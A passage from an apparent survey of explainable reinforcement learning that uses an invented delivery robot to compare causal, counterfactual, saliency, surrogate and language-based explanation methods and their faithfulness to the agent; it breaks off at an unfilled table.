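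Madumal and colleagues partly avoid this by fitting their equations during training, when an agent is still trying actions that it will later reject. Zhang and colleagues use the play of a trained agent, so their method is more exposed to the problem.

In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) randomly perturb a trained agent's actions while it runs and observe how this affects the total reward. From the results, they learn a simplified causal model that responds to interventions roughly as the full system does. They report that the method revealed biases and failure modes in agents for pendulum control and robot table tennis.

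Random perturbation adds the variety that the records lack. It also rules out a hidden common cause, since the weather can't influence a random number. But it explains why a policy succeeds or fails, not why the agent prefers one action to another. Sending the delivery robot down wet paths at random would also cause some falls, unless the developer had a good simulator. And even a developer who knew the exact average effects could not work out from them what would have happened on one particular trip.

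### True of the world but false of the agent

An explanation may still be wrong about the agent even if the causal graph is complete and every equation is correct. Madumal and colleagues describe their model as an approximation of how the environment responds to the agent's actions. The chain Wetness → Slips → Damage is a fact about the campus, but the robot may have learned nothing about water and simply avoid dark paving, which was usually wet when the robot fell.

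Painting a dry path dark would expose the error. Wetness is still 0, so the equations predict 0.05 slips on either route, and the short route is faster. The action influence model therefore gives no reason to take the longer route, but the robot takes it anyway. On wet days, the model gives a convincing reason for the same behaviour, so nobody would notice the error.

Miller distinguishes an explanation of how a system reached a decision from a justification, which shows why the decision is good but may not describe how the system made it. When the robot avoids dark paving, the causal chain involving water only justifies its route. That may be enough for a manager who wants to know whether the long route was sensible, but a developer who relies on this justification will look for the fault in the wrong place.

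*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a method with the same weakness. It trains a model of the environment, s′ = f(s, a), alongside the policy and scores the importance of each feature by the derivative ∂s′/∂s, which is how much the next state changes when the feature changes. The policy does not appear in this formula, so a robot that avoids water and a robot that avoids dark paving would get the same scores whenever they took the same action in the same state. The survey reports that the scores had 82 per cent lower variance than random attributions, but random attribution is a very easy baseline to beat, and low variance does not show that the scores measure the right thing.

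The 2023 causal world model narrows the gap because it is used both to train the agent and to explain it, so the agent has at least learned from the effects the explanation describes. However, if every wet path in that model were also dark, the agent could still learn to respond to colour. Zhang and colleagues include the agent's actions as variables in some of their tests, which allows arrows from features to actions, but they describe their graphs as surrogates for the agent's behaviour, not accounts of its reasoning. Their method would also have difficulty separating water from darkness if the two nearly always occurred together in the recorded trips.

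The most direct test is to change one feature while the agent is running. In a simulator, the developer could recolour the paving without wetting it and watch which way the robot turns. Saliency methods also alter the input, but their maps need separate testing for faithfulness to the agent.

### Choosing among true causes

Even if this test shows that dark paving causes the detour, many other things cause it too. In Miller's informal summary of Halpern and Pearl's definition, a cause must meet three conditions: the cause and the event both happened, the event would not have happened without the cause, and the cause includes nothing irrelevant. The overnight rain, the address on the parcel, the designers' penalty for damage and a bad fall during training could all qualify.

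Miller concludes from a review of more than 250 publications in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science that people rarely expect a complete list of causes and usually select one or two. He therefore distinguishes explanation from causal attribution, which only identifies the causes. Showing a layperson a causal graph is attribution, and the person still has to work out the explanation. One of the eight experienced strategy gamers who tried CausalXRL had this difficulty. The player was puzzled by two arrows, which showed that each of two unit types reduced the other, until the experimenter helped clarify that the agent was trading one off against the other.

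The question itself helps to narrow the choice. Miller argues that people ask why one thing happened instead of another, even when they don't mention the alternative, which he calls the foil. A good answer gives a difference between the two cases, a principle that Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) takes from the philosopher Peter Lipton. The robot's detour has different explanations depending on the foil:

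| Foil | Question | A cause that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Another action | Why did it take the long route and not the short one? | The short route was dark |
| Another agent | Why did it go round when the older robot drove straight on? | Only this robot had fallen on dark paving in training |
| Another time | Why did it go round today but not yesterday? | Rain darkened the path overnight |

The penalty for damage contributes to the detour in every row, but citing it answers none of the questions if both robots have the same penalty and the penalty hasn't changed since yesterday. If the operator asks only "Why did it go round?", the system has to guess the foil. She may have expected the robot to wait for the path to dry, in which case the answer is probably the delivery deadline.

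Explanations from the action influence model reflect the contrast when someone asks about a named alternative. Otherwise, they include the two ends of the causal chain and omit the middle. Madumal and colleagues base this choice on evidence that people find goals especially important in explaining actions, but they make no assumptions about what the listener already knows. An operator who knows that slips cause damage may need the middle of a longer chain explained.

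Selecting which causes to mention also makes manipulation possible. Miller notes that an explainer who wants to be trusted may prefer a convincing reason to the most likely one. A supplier could blame every detour on the rain, which would be true on wet days, and never mention colour.

### Ranking causes by simulating alternatives

Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, select causes by simulation. Their system, CEMA, explains the decisions of a self-driving car among other vehicles. It follows a psychological theory by Quillien and Lucas, who propose that people imagine alternatives close to what happened and choose the factors that most often accompany the outcome. CEMA needs no causal graph, only a program that can simulate how the traffic might develop:

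1. It rolls the scene back to a moment before the action in question.
2. It simulates 100 ways the scene could continue, with the other vehicles pursuing various goals. For each run, it records the car's rewards and whether the action occurred.
3. To find the purpose of the action, it compares the average of each type of reward in runs with the action and runs without it. The type with the largest difference ranks first.
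4. To find what in the traffic prompted the action, it describes the vehicles by yes-or-no features, such as "slows down" or "turns right". It then fits a logistic regression that predicts the action from these features and ranks them by their weights.

In one scenario, a vehicle cuts in front of the car and slows down, and the car changes lanes. When the passenger asks why, CEMA answers that changing lanes will decrease the time to the goal. When the passenger asks why again, CEMA answers that the other vehicle will be slower, and after a third question, that the vehicle will decelerate and turn right. Each answer gives one cause, and the passenger decides whether to ask for more.

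Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA in four scenarios, and the causes it identified agreed with experts' written explanations. CEMA still found the main causes in the lane-change scenario when the number of vehicles was increased to 20, which produced 180 features, most of them irrelevant. The ranking of causes also changed little with fewer simulations or less accurate predictions of the other vehicles.

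Fifty-four people explained the car's behaviour in their own words, and another 200 rated these explanations and CEMA's on a five-point scale, without having to use them for anything. CEMA's explanations scored about 3.3 on average, 0.16 points higher than the best human ones. The reported p-value for this difference is .21, although the estimate and its standard error of 0.08 imply a value near .05. Either way, CEMA did at least as well as the human writers. Trust was 0.11 points higher among people who had already seen the explanations, but remained low.

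CEMA doesn't need the hand-drawn graph and returns a short list of causes, but the car in these tests used a planner, not a learned policy. While searching for a route, the planner tries several actions from the same situation, so some runs contain the lane change and others don't. A delivery robot that always picks the action with the highest Q-value would take the long route in every run from the wet junction, so step 3 would have no runs with a different action to compare.

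Starting the simulations a day earlier would let the weather vary, but the comparison would be misleading because the runs with the detour would be wet and those without it dry. Damage would average −0.5 in both groups, while time would average −4 with the detour and −2 without it. The detour would appear to waste time without reducing damage, even though it prevents slips whenever the path is wet. For a fair comparison, the developer would have to force the robot down each route in the same weather.

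Step 4 has a related problem because it ranks features by correlation across the simulations. If every wet path in the simulator is also dark, the regression can't show whether the robot responds to wetness or darkness. A simulator that varies rain and colour independently could separate the two, but its designers would first have to suspect that colour matters.

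## What would have happened if the agent had acted otherwise

Suppose the delivery robot takes the long, dry route and arrives late but undamaged. The campus operator could ask what would have had to be different at the junction for the robot to take the short route, which is a counterfactual question about the robot's policy. She could also ask what would have happened if the robot had taken the short route anyway, which is a counterfactual question about the campus.

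A developer asks about changed situations to find the cue that sets off a detour, and an operator asks about them to find a way of changing the agent's behaviour without retraining it, such as having the path swept. Questions about changed actions matter more to people who judge a decision afterwards, such as a manager wondering whether the detours are worth the delay, or an investigator deciding whether another route would have prevented a fall.

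A changed situation is easier to study than a changed action, because the developer can alter the state, run the policy on it and see which action it outputs. To study a changed action, she has to know what would have happened on campus, on that particular trip, if the robot had taken it.

### Changing the situation

Counterfactual explanations of this kind identify a change in the input that would change the agent's action. Saulières notes that research on learned agents has produced relatively few of them. Many changes would send the robot down the short route, including moving it to a different campus, so a method needs a way to choose among them.

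The usual starting point is to find the smallest change to the actual state that makes the policy pick the action the user asked about. The smallest change can be the one that alters the fewest features or the one with the smallest total difference, and these two measures may select different states.

The robot that avoids dark paving works on a campus whose pale stone darkens when wet. After rain, the short route is wet and dark. The smallest change that would alter the robot's choice is to make the path pale but leave it wet. Wet stone on this campus is never pale, so an explanation based on that change describes a state the operator will never see.

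A plausibility test rejects altered states whose features don't fit together. Drying the path changes both its wetness and its colour, which is a larger change than changing its wetness alone, but a possible one. A reachability test also requires that actions and ordinary events could lead from the present state to the altered one, with a reasonable probability and in the time available. If the stone takes three hours to dry and the parcel is due in 20 minutes, a dry path is plausible but unreachable.

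| Altered state | Features changed | Plausible | Reachable in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The path is wet but pale | 1 | No | No |
| The path is dry and pale | 2 | Yes | No |
| The path is dry and pale, and the parcel is due this evening | 3 | Yes | Yes, if the customer agrees |

The operator can act only on the last row. The developer may prefer the first row for testing whether the robot responds to colour or to water. But the network may respond erratically to an impossible state, so she should check the result against states that occur.

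Plausibility is harder to test when the state is an image. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2025) mentions a method by Olson and colleagues that shows a minimally altered state in which the agent acts differently. A later method it mentions, by Huber and colleagues, generates such states with adversarial learning, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. This favours images that look real. But a picture of a wet, pale path could look real to anyone who doesn't know how the stone looks when wet, and a single picture can't show whether the robot could reach that state.

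### One safe trip and three answers

Now suppose, with new invented figures, that the dry route damages the robot on 10 per cent of trips and the wet route on 50 per cent. The robot took the dry route and was undamaged. How likely is it that the wet route would have damaged it?

The safe arrival is evidence about the conditions of this trip, such as the load or the state of the wheels. The risk on the other route may therefore differ from 50 per cent, which is the risk for a new trip about which nothing is known. A structural causal model represents such unrecorded conditions by a noise term, U. To compute the counterfactual, the developer finds the values of U that fit what happened, replaces the action, and works out the result for those values. She therefore needs to know how the same U affects both routes.

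Let U be a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and let the dry route damage the robot whenever U is below 0.1. Here are three ways in which the noise could affect the wet route:

- **Shared weakness.** The wet route causes damage when U is below 0.5. A low U might mean a worn wheel, which is bad on any surface. The safe arrival means that U was at least 0.1, so the damaging values that remain run from 0.1 to 0.5. The answer is 0.4/0.9, or 44 per cent.
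- **Separate accidents.** Damage on the wet route depends on a second random number that has nothing to do with U. The safe arrival is then no evidence about the wet route, and the answer is 50 per cent.
- **Opposite weaknesses.** The wet route causes damage when U is at least 0.5. A low U might mean a heavy load, which tips the robot over on the dry route's kerbs but gives it grip on wet stone. The safe arrival rules out none of the damaging values, so the answer is 0.5/0.9, or 56 per cent.

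The same results in numbers of trips, for every 100 sets of conditions, are as follows:

| Noise model | Damage on both routes | Damage on the wet route only | Share of the 90 safe dry trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weakness | 10 | 40 | 44% |
| Separate accidents | 5 | 45 | 50% |
| Opposite weaknesses | 0 | 50 | 56% |

In every row, the dry route causes damage 10 times and the wet route 50 times. The developer could send the robot down each route a million times and still not know which row is right, because each trip uses only one route. She could learn more by weighing the load and inspecting the wheels before each trip, which would turn some of the noise into recorded variables.

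With these risks, the answer must lie between 44 and 56 per cent under any noise model, because between 0 and 10 of the trips must fall in the column for both routes. The range is narrow only because the dry route is fairly safe. If both routes had a 50 per cent risk, the answer could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent.

### The Gumbel-max assumption

Many researchers choose one noise model and compute a single answer. The most common choice comes from Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*. Each possible outcome j gets the score

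log p_j + g_j

where p_j is its probability and g_j is random noise from a bell-like but lopsided curve, the Gumbel distribution. The outcome with the highest score occurs, which reproduces the original probabilities exactly. For a counterfactual, the method samples noise values that fit the actual outcome, swaps in the probabilities for the other action, and sees which outcome now scores highest.

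The extra assumption is that the same noise values apply to both actions. This gives the model a property that Oberst and Sontag call counterfactual stability. The outcome can change from i to j only if the new action multiplies the probability of j by more than it multiplies the probability of i. Moving the robot from the dry route to the wet one multiplies the probability of damage by 5 and the probability of a safe arrival by 0.56, so the move could turn a safe trip into a damaging one but not the reverse. This is the shared-weakness model, so the Gumbel-max answer is 44 per cent.

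Stability sounds reasonable, but Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that it can't be tested with data. If heavy loads do protect the robot on wet stone, the 44 per cent figure is wrong, and records of routes and damage would never reveal the error.

With three or more outcomes, stability doesn't lead to a unique model. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) reports that later work found stable mechanisms other than Gumbel-max. Gumbel-max becomes the only candidate if we also assume that each outcome's score is a fixed value plus independent noise, an assumption named after the psychologist Thurstone. That assumption also needs justification from outside the data.

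*Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues, 2021) proposes choosing a mechanism for its usefulness, for example because it gives the least variable estimate of the difference between two treatments. This makes sense for averages, which are the same under every compatible mechanism. But the mechanisms give different answers about a single trip, and usefulness is a poor reason to believe one of those answers over another.

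Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, object that Gumbel-max can give strange answers even though it is stable. In their small example, an agent could have moved to any of three states, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and it moved to the second. From a different starting point, the probabilities would have been 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Gumbel-max raises the third state's probability from 0.60 to 0.65, although the agent could have reached that state from the original starting point and did not. They argue that a possible outcome that did not occur should not become more likely in the counterfactual.

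They add this rule to stability and compute the lowest and highest probability over all the causal models that remain. In the example, both bounds equal the original probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, whereas without the two assumptions they run from 0 to 1. The rule would also exclude the robot's 56 per cent, since damage was possible on the dry route and did not occur. But the rule fails in an ordinary case, where the heavy load helps on wet stone. The bounds are more cautious than a single Gumbel-max figure, but they still depend on assumptions that the developer has to justify using her knowledge of the robot.

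*Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models* (Haugh and Singal, 2022) had already computed bounds instead of fixing the mechanism. It did so for a breast cancer case in which the patient's state is partly hidden and changes over time.

### When the risks are also uncertain

The calculation so far assumes that the risks of 10 and 50 per cent are exact. If the robot has made only a few wet trips, the developer may know only that the wet risk is between 40 and 60 per cent. The lowest possible answer is then (0.4 − 0.1)/0.9, or 33 per cent, and the highest is 0.6/0.9, or 67 per cent. Here, having few trips adds more uncertainty than the noise does.

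*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) handles both kinds of uncertainty together. Its method takes a recorded sequence of actions and searches for the fewest changes that would have achieved a required expected return under every set of probabilities the data support and every causal model its assumptions allow. A change that works only under the best estimate of the risks is therefore not sufficient. For the delivery robot, the method might identify one turn it should have made differently.

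An omitted variable can cause a larger error than either source of uncertainty. Oberst and Sontag built a simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and recorded 1,000 patients under a good treatment policy. They then removed the patients' glucose levels and diabetes status from the records and trained a new policy on the remaining data. The new policy scored higher than the old one under standard evaluation methods but did worse in the simulator.

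Counterfactuals computed from the incomplete records were just as optimistic. About 10 per cent of the patients had died but would most likely have been discharged under the new policy, according to these counterfactuals. For one such patient, the full record showed that the new policy would have stopped treatment while glucose was dangerously low. The model built from the incomplete records gave a high chance of discharge whenever the other three vital signs were normal and treatment stopped. The counterfactual was wrong, but it gave a doctor a specific claim to check against the patient's chart, which an average score for the policy would not have done.

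### Comparing the agent's path with the user's

An operator who asks "why not the short route?" wants to know what is wrong with that route, and may have little use for a probability. Alabdulkarim and colleagues answer such questions with a short sentence that compares two simulated paths. They call this an experiential explanation because it uses information about the agent's training that the finished policy no longer contains.

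The information comes from influence predictors, extra models that learn beside the agent from the same experience but have no effect on its choices. There is one for each source of reward, such as deliveries or falls. The predictor for source c learns

U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′)

This resembles the Q-learning target, except that it includes only one source of reward and ignores the sign. A penalty therefore counts as a strong influence instead of a loss. When a user proposes a different action, the system does the following:

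1. It simulates the path that the agent would take from the current state.
2. It simulates a second path that starts with the user's action and then follows the agent's policy. The user can also specify more of the path.
3. It averages each predictor's values along both paths and leaves out any source of reward that influences them about equally.
4. It puts the remaining differences into a sentence template.

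For the robot, the explanation might be that the short route passes close to places where it could fall and the long route is safer. Unlike reward decomposition, the method leaves the agent's network unchanged, but it still requires observing the training and having a simulator or a good model of the environment.

Because the formula takes a maximum, the value for falls is the discounted penalty the robot would receive if it headed for the nearest fall. With a penalty of 5 and γ at 0.9, a fall that the robot could reach on its third step gives a value of 4.05, even if its policy would always steer it away. The predictor therefore measures how near a danger is, not the expected damage. An explanation could make a route past some stairs sound dangerous even though the robot handles them safely every day. When the researchers used all the predictors together to guess the agent's next action,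 they were right 72 per cent of the time in a simple grid world and 73 per cent in a more complex game.

The researchers tested the explanations with people in both settings. In the grid world, 81 participants predicted whether an agent would go up or down to reach its goal. The researchers chose the dangerous objects so that everyone's first prediction was wrong. Participants then saw an explanation, made a second prediction, saw another explanation, and made a third prediction.

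| Explanation | Both later predictions right |
|---|---|
| Experiential | 85.7% |
| Average Q-values of the two paths | 66.7% |
| Heat map of the agent's values | 63.2% |
| None | 55.0% |

Only the difference from the group with no explanation was statistically significant, and each group had about 20 people. The experiential sentence also named the dangerous objects, while people shown the numbers or the heat map had to work these out themselves. The advantage may come mostly from naming these objects, which a much simpler system could also do.

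The second study used Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, with 15 influence predictors and 96 participants. The researchers replaced the game's pictures with unrelated ones so that nobody could rely on knowing Minecraft. With experiential explanations, correct predictions rose from 40.6 per cent to 71.9 per cent. They stayed at 28.1 per cent for people who saw the agent's values, and fell from 37.5 to 34.4 per cent for people who saw no explanation. The experiential group was also best at ranking the influences on the agent. However, one member of that group who answered everything correctly still complained of not knowing the agent's goal.

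### Showing the alternative on screen

Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, show people visually where an alternative action would have led. Their method, COViz, runs the agent in simulation and saves every state. From each state, it makes the agent take its second-best action and then follow its policy for a few more steps, before returning to the saved state. In their highway simulator, a green car follows the chosen path while a red outline splits off along the alternative path.

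COViz can also select scenes for a summary by comparing the agent's estimated value of the last state on each path and keeping the scenes with the largest differences. The researchers first tried selecting scenes by the gap between Q-values, as HIGHLIGHTS does, but the car often steered straight back after the forced action, so the two paths looked almost the same. The delivery robot might likewise turn round after one step onto the wet path, and the operator would not see the stairs further on. Amitai and colleagues suggest forcing a series of actions in future versions.

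The COViz studies used three driving agents that earned different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. Participants watched four scenes of an agent and judged which of two rewards it prioritized. Each person saw one kind of explanation in the first study and all three in the second.

| What participants saw | First study (115 people) | Second study (49 people) |
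|---|---|---|
| Scenes without explanations | 31% | Not tested |
| Alternative outcomes | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Alternative outcomes and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

The combination was significantly better than either form alone in both studies (p < .001). In the second study, participants always saw the combination last, so practice may have helped, but the first study didn't have this problem and gave almost the same result. The separate forms did less well than the paper suggests. It describes their results as better than random, but guessing between two rewards would be right half the time, so the description is true only if participants had more than two answers to choose from. The paper also doesn't report a test comparing alternative outcomes alone with plain scenes.

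In the second study, 28 of the 49 participants ranked alternative outcomes first, and 26 ranked the combination last. One participant called the combination too confusing.

Participants in these studies judged what an agent values, not what would have happened on a particular occasion. A simulated path is weaker evidence of what would have happened than it looks. Unless the simulator reproduces the unrecorded conditions of the actual trip, the robot would be damaged in half of the simulated runs down the wet route, whichever of the three noise models is true. A video shows only one of those runs, so an operator who sees the robot fall on the wet stairs may conclude that the detour saved it, even though the next run could have shown it arriving early and unharmed.

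## Whether an explanation is faithful to the agent

If the delivery robot avoids dark paving, the explanation "it went round because the path was wet" can fit everything the operator sees and still be wrong about why the robot did so.

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reports what determined the agent's behaviour. People often judge explanations by other properties, which are easier to check:

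| Property | What it compares | A check for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The explanation with what determined the action | Change the supposed cause and see whether the route changes |
| Plausibility | The explanation with what the listener already believes | Ask the operator whether it sounds right |
| Fidelity | A surrogate's outputs with the agent's | Count the junctions where both choose the same route |
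| Simplicity | The explanation with the listener's time and ability | See whether she can repeat it after one reading |

"It went round because the path was dark" is simple and faithful, but it sounds less sensible than the sentence about water, so an operator choosing between them would probably pick the wrong one.

In *Decisions that Explain Themselves*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022) interviewed ten practitioners who use explanation tools with learned agents, and some had met this problem. One worked on a self-driving car that had sped up. The explanation program's stated reason was that the next traffic light was about to turn green and might not stay green for long. The practitioner doubted that the policy could reason so far ahead and suspected that the car had sped up because the road went downhill. Another had seen a program give similar explanations for opposite actions in two similar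 situations, so the stated reason could not account for the agent's choice. Wu and colleagues found that both programs had learned from explanations written by people who had watched an agent. Such a program learns what an observer would say about an action, so its explanations are plausible whether or not they are true.

### Leaving things out for a novice

An explanation for a novice has to leave things out, but it can still be faithful. Suppose the robot takes the long route whenever the paving on the short one is dark, unless the parcel is due within ten minutes. The developer needs the whole rule, but a porter might hear only that the robot goes round dark paving. If 4 per cent of parcels are that urgent, he will predict the route correctly at about 96 per cent of junctions with dark paving.

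Whether the shortened explanation is good enough depends on when the porter works. If urgent parcels only go out after five o'clock, a porter on the morning shift doesn't need to know about them. An evening porter who hasn't been told about them might leave a trolley on the short path because he thinks the robot never uses it after rain, so the system should add the exception for him. A shortened explanation is acceptable as long as the person predicts the agent correctly in the situations he will meet.

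Replacing "dark" with "wet" because water sounds like a better reason makes the explanation unfaithful. The porter's predictions might be just as good for months, since the pale stone on this campus darkens only when it is wet. But they would fail as soon as a contractor laid dark stone, and adding an exception about urgent parcels would not fix the explanation. Correct predictions are therefore good evidence of faithfulness only if some of them come from situations where the faithful explanation and the plausible one lead to different predictions.

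### What people read into saliency maps

A saliency map can be right that a region matters while the viewer's guess about why it matters is wrong.

Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour, in 11 of the papers, that relied on saliency maps. Forty of these claims proposed an explanation of what the agent was doing, but only three came with further experiments. Some would be hard to test. For example, one claim was that an agent had noticed a diver and misunderstood it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could show that the agent had not "misunderstood" the diver.

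They recommend stating each claim in three parts: what is salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about it, and the behaviour that results. For the robot, the claim might be that the paving is salient because the robot has learned to recognise wet ground, and that the robot therefore avoids wet paths. This version can be proved wrong, because it predicts that the robot will ignore paving that is dark but dry.

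Atrey and colleagues tested such claims by changing the state of the game instead of the picture. Blurring or masking pixels, the usual way to make a saliency map, can produce an image the game would never draw. They used ToyBox, a set of rebuilt Atari games in which a researcher can set the position of each object and let the game draw the scene normally. They also distinguished changes that preserve the concept in question from "fat-hand" changes, which unintentionally alter other relevant things. Moving a dark patch from the left path to the right one would preserve the concept of a dark path. Pouring water on the path to test the effect of colour would be a fat-hand change, because it also alters the moisture reading and the grip.

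The researchers trained agents for two games and tested three readings of their maps:

- **Aiming at tunnels.** In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to remove bricks. The map was bright around a gap in the wall of bricks, which fits the popular idea that agents learn to aim at such tunnels. The researchers slid the bricks sideways. The brightness should have followed the tunnel, but it weakened when the bricks moved left and grew when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the pattern.
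- **Using the score as a guide.** In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's own figure. One reading was that the agent used the score to find its way around the board. The researchers reset the displayed score, randomised it, froze it or made it count down. Each change affected how many points the agent earned, usually because it died early, but the brightness of the score stayed close to its original course.
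- **Watching nearby enemies.** Enemies in Amidar seemed to become brighter as they approached the player. In 1,000 recorded frames, no correlation between brightness and distance was stronger than 0.3. When the researchers moved the enemies themselves, none was stronger than 0.07.

The readings about tunnels and enemies failed. The score is a harder case, because the agent's play changed when the display changed, so the map correctly showed that the score mattered. However, the map looked much the same whether the agent was playing normally or heading for an early death, so its brightness gave little indication of what the agent was doing with the score.

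These experiments can't show how often people misread saliency maps. There were only three, and the researchers chose behaviours that looked atypical, interesting or popular. The Breakout test also compared one map with another and did not measure whether the agent still aimed at the tunnel after the tunnel moved. The original map might have faithfully shown an agent responding to a gap in one particular place, in which case the mistake would be using the general word "tunnel" for that gap.

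### Agents with a known reason

A stricter test would use agents whose reasons the researchers already know. The experiment described earlier, in which an agent had learned to rely on an added hint, was such a test because the researchers knew what the saliency maps should show. Atrey and colleagues noted that others had critically evaluated saliency maps for image classifiers, but that no such literature existed for learned agents.

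A developer could build a small benchmark from two versions of the delivery robot. One receives the moisture reading and a camera image without colour or brightness, so it can't respond to dark paving. The other receives the full image but no moisture reading. It trains on paths where wetness and colour vary independently enough for her to confirm that it follows colour. She then shows both robots 100 wet, dark paths, and both go round every one.

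An explanation method that always gives the water as the reason would be right about the first robot and wrong about the second. All 200 of its explanations would sound sensible, but it would score 50 per cent, the same as tossing a coin. User ratings would not reveal this, and neither would a test of whether people can predict the robots' routes on those paths.

A method that detects a single planted cause in such a benchmark might still fail on a policy that weighs twenty features together. The developer also has to confirm by intervention that each robot learned to use the cue she intended, since removing another cue doesn't guarantee that it did.

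### How often a surrogate agrees

A surrogate makes explicit claims about what the agent will do, so it is easier to score. Half of the surrogate works that Saulières counted use decision trees. The usual measure of fidelity is the share of states in which the surrogate π̂ picks the same action as the agent's policy π:

fidelity = (1/n) Σ 1[π̂(sᵢ) = π(sᵢ)]

The bracket equals 1 if the two actions match and 0 if they don't, and n is the number of states in the sample. CausalXRL's accuracy at predicting actions in MicroRTS is a score of this kind.

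The result depends heavily on which states the researcher samples. Suppose the robot goes round dark paving and a surrogate tree has the rule "if the path is wet, go round". In a year, the robot meets 1,000 junctions, of which 300 are wet and dark, 680 are dry and pale, and 20 are dry but dark. The rule's action differs from the robot's only at the 20 junctions that are dry but dark.

| Sample (invented figures) | Fidelity |
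|---|---|
| All 1,000 junctions | 98% |
| The 700 junctions on dry days | 97% |
| The 20 dry junctions where the robot took the long route | 0% |
| Simulated junctions with every mix of wet or dry and dark or pale, equally often | 50% |

All four figures are correct. A supplier would probably advertise the first, but a developer investigating complaints about dry-day detours needs the third. A rule that always predicts the short route would score 68 per cent on the full sample, so a fidelity score means little without a comparison to a trivial rule.

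It also matters whether the tree or the robot's own policy is driving when the states are recorded. If the tree were driving, the robot would take the short route over dry, dark paving and soon reach a flight of stairs that it normally avoids. The robot's own records contain no states on those stairs, so they can't show what either policy would do there. This matters little for explaining the robot's ordinary trips, but a great deal if the operator wants to know what the robot would do after someone forced it down the short route.

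Wu and colleagues interviewed a practitioner whose decision tree imitated a game-playing agent. Its explanations of simple actions were useless, such as that one unit attacked because it saw another, and its explanations of more sophisticated actions were obviously wrong. A surrogate can be faithful on average because it matches the agent on routine decisions, but still fail on the unusual ones that people want explained.

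Even if a rule matched the agent's action in every recorded state, the agent's reason for acting would remain uncertain. If the 20 dry, dark junctions had never occurred, the wetness rule and the colour rule would both score 100 per cent. How much reward is lost when a surrogate replaces the agent is a separate question.

### Sentences computed from the agent's responses

Many listeners would rather read a sentence than a tree or a map, and there are several ways to produce one. LangXRL, the system that Wu and colleagues built after their interviews, fills in a fixed template and uses no language model to write its explanations. It gets the content by querying the agent:

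1. An image-recognition program finds the objects in the agent's view.
2. The system blanks out one object and runs the policy again. It measures the object's influence by how much the probabilities of the agent's actions change, using a standard quantity called the Jensen-Shannon divergence.
3. It repeats this over successive time steps and joins objects that influence one another into a graph.
4. It finds the object that most influenced the decision and the object that the decision most affected, and puts both into a sentence such as "I observed a pedestrian moving rightward, so I brake to avoid the pedestrian."

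This is closer to the agent than a program that imitates human explanations, since the first part of the sentence comes from a test on the policy. But the divergence measures any change in the probabilities, including those of actions the agent didn't take. Suppose the robot picks the long route with probability 0.6 and the short one with 0.4. Blanking out a sign leaves the long route at 0.6 but moves the other 0.4 from the short route to waiting, which gives the sign an influence of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Blanking out a dark patch cuts the long route to 0.3 and raises the short one to 0.7, which gives the patch an influence of only 0.07. So the system would name the sign, even though only the patch made the robot more likely to take the long route.

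The word "to" in the template also implies that the agent intended the effect, when the system has detected only that the decision affected the pedestrian. For example, a robot that takes the long route may delay a cyclist there without having chosen the route for that purpose.

Seven developers and seven end users tried LangXRL on simulated driving and on battles in StarCraft II. To test whether it helped developers notice faults, Wu and colleagues replaced the agent's decisions at ten moments in each task. In the driving task, the developers found 61 of the 70 replaced decisions (87.1 per cent), compared with 66.2 per cent for a baseline trained on human explanations. They also reported 33 other decisions as abnormal, and other practitioners agreed about 27 of them.

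This is indirect evidence of faithfulness. A replaced decision did not come from the policy, so there was no true reason for it, and a good explanation system should produce an explanation that doesn't fit. One developer said that something must be wrong if the system highlights low health but the unit attacks. The test doesn't show that the system named the right object for ordinary decisions. Much of the difference may also come from the interface, since LangXRL had a replay, highlighted history and controls for editing what the agent observed, while the baseline offered only plain text.

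One participant with long experience of the StarCraft II task was impressed that LangXRL's explanation included concentrating fire on one enemy, and concluded that it truthfully reflected how the agents made decisions. The explanation was plausible because the participant knew this was a good strategy, but the participant had no independent way of knowing how the agents chose their targets. The editing controls offer a better check, because a user can change the supposed cause and see whether the agent acts differently. However, some participants did not know how to use the controls effectively, and in long episodes users often did not know where to start.

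### Sentences written by a language model

A large language model can rewrite the same explanation for a porter, a manager or an engineer in seconds. This makes it attractive for tailoring, but it can also easily produce fluent sentences that have little to do with the agent.

*Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning* (Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of getting explanations from language models. The agents balanced a pole on a cart or landed a spacecraft in the game Lunar Lander. For each decision, the researchers gave the language model the state, the action and how much each feature had contributed to the action, which they calculated from the agent's network using Integrated Gradients. The basic prompt also included the rules of the game and warnings about common mistakes.

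In chain-of-thought prompting, the model reasons through a series of steps and then writes its explanation. In tree search, it criticises and revises its explanation over four rounds, and the system keeps the version with the highest score. In fine-tuning, the researchers train the model further on 500 checked examples per game, written by another language model, o1-preview.

People then scored the explanations from 0 to 2 on soundness and on what the researchers call fidelity. Soundness means that the explanation gets the physics right and connects the action to the agent's goal. Their "fidelity" means that it mentions the features at the top of the list, which is different from the agreement between a surrogate and an agent. These are the average scores for Lunar Lander, with soundness first:

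| Model | Chain of thought | Tree search | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
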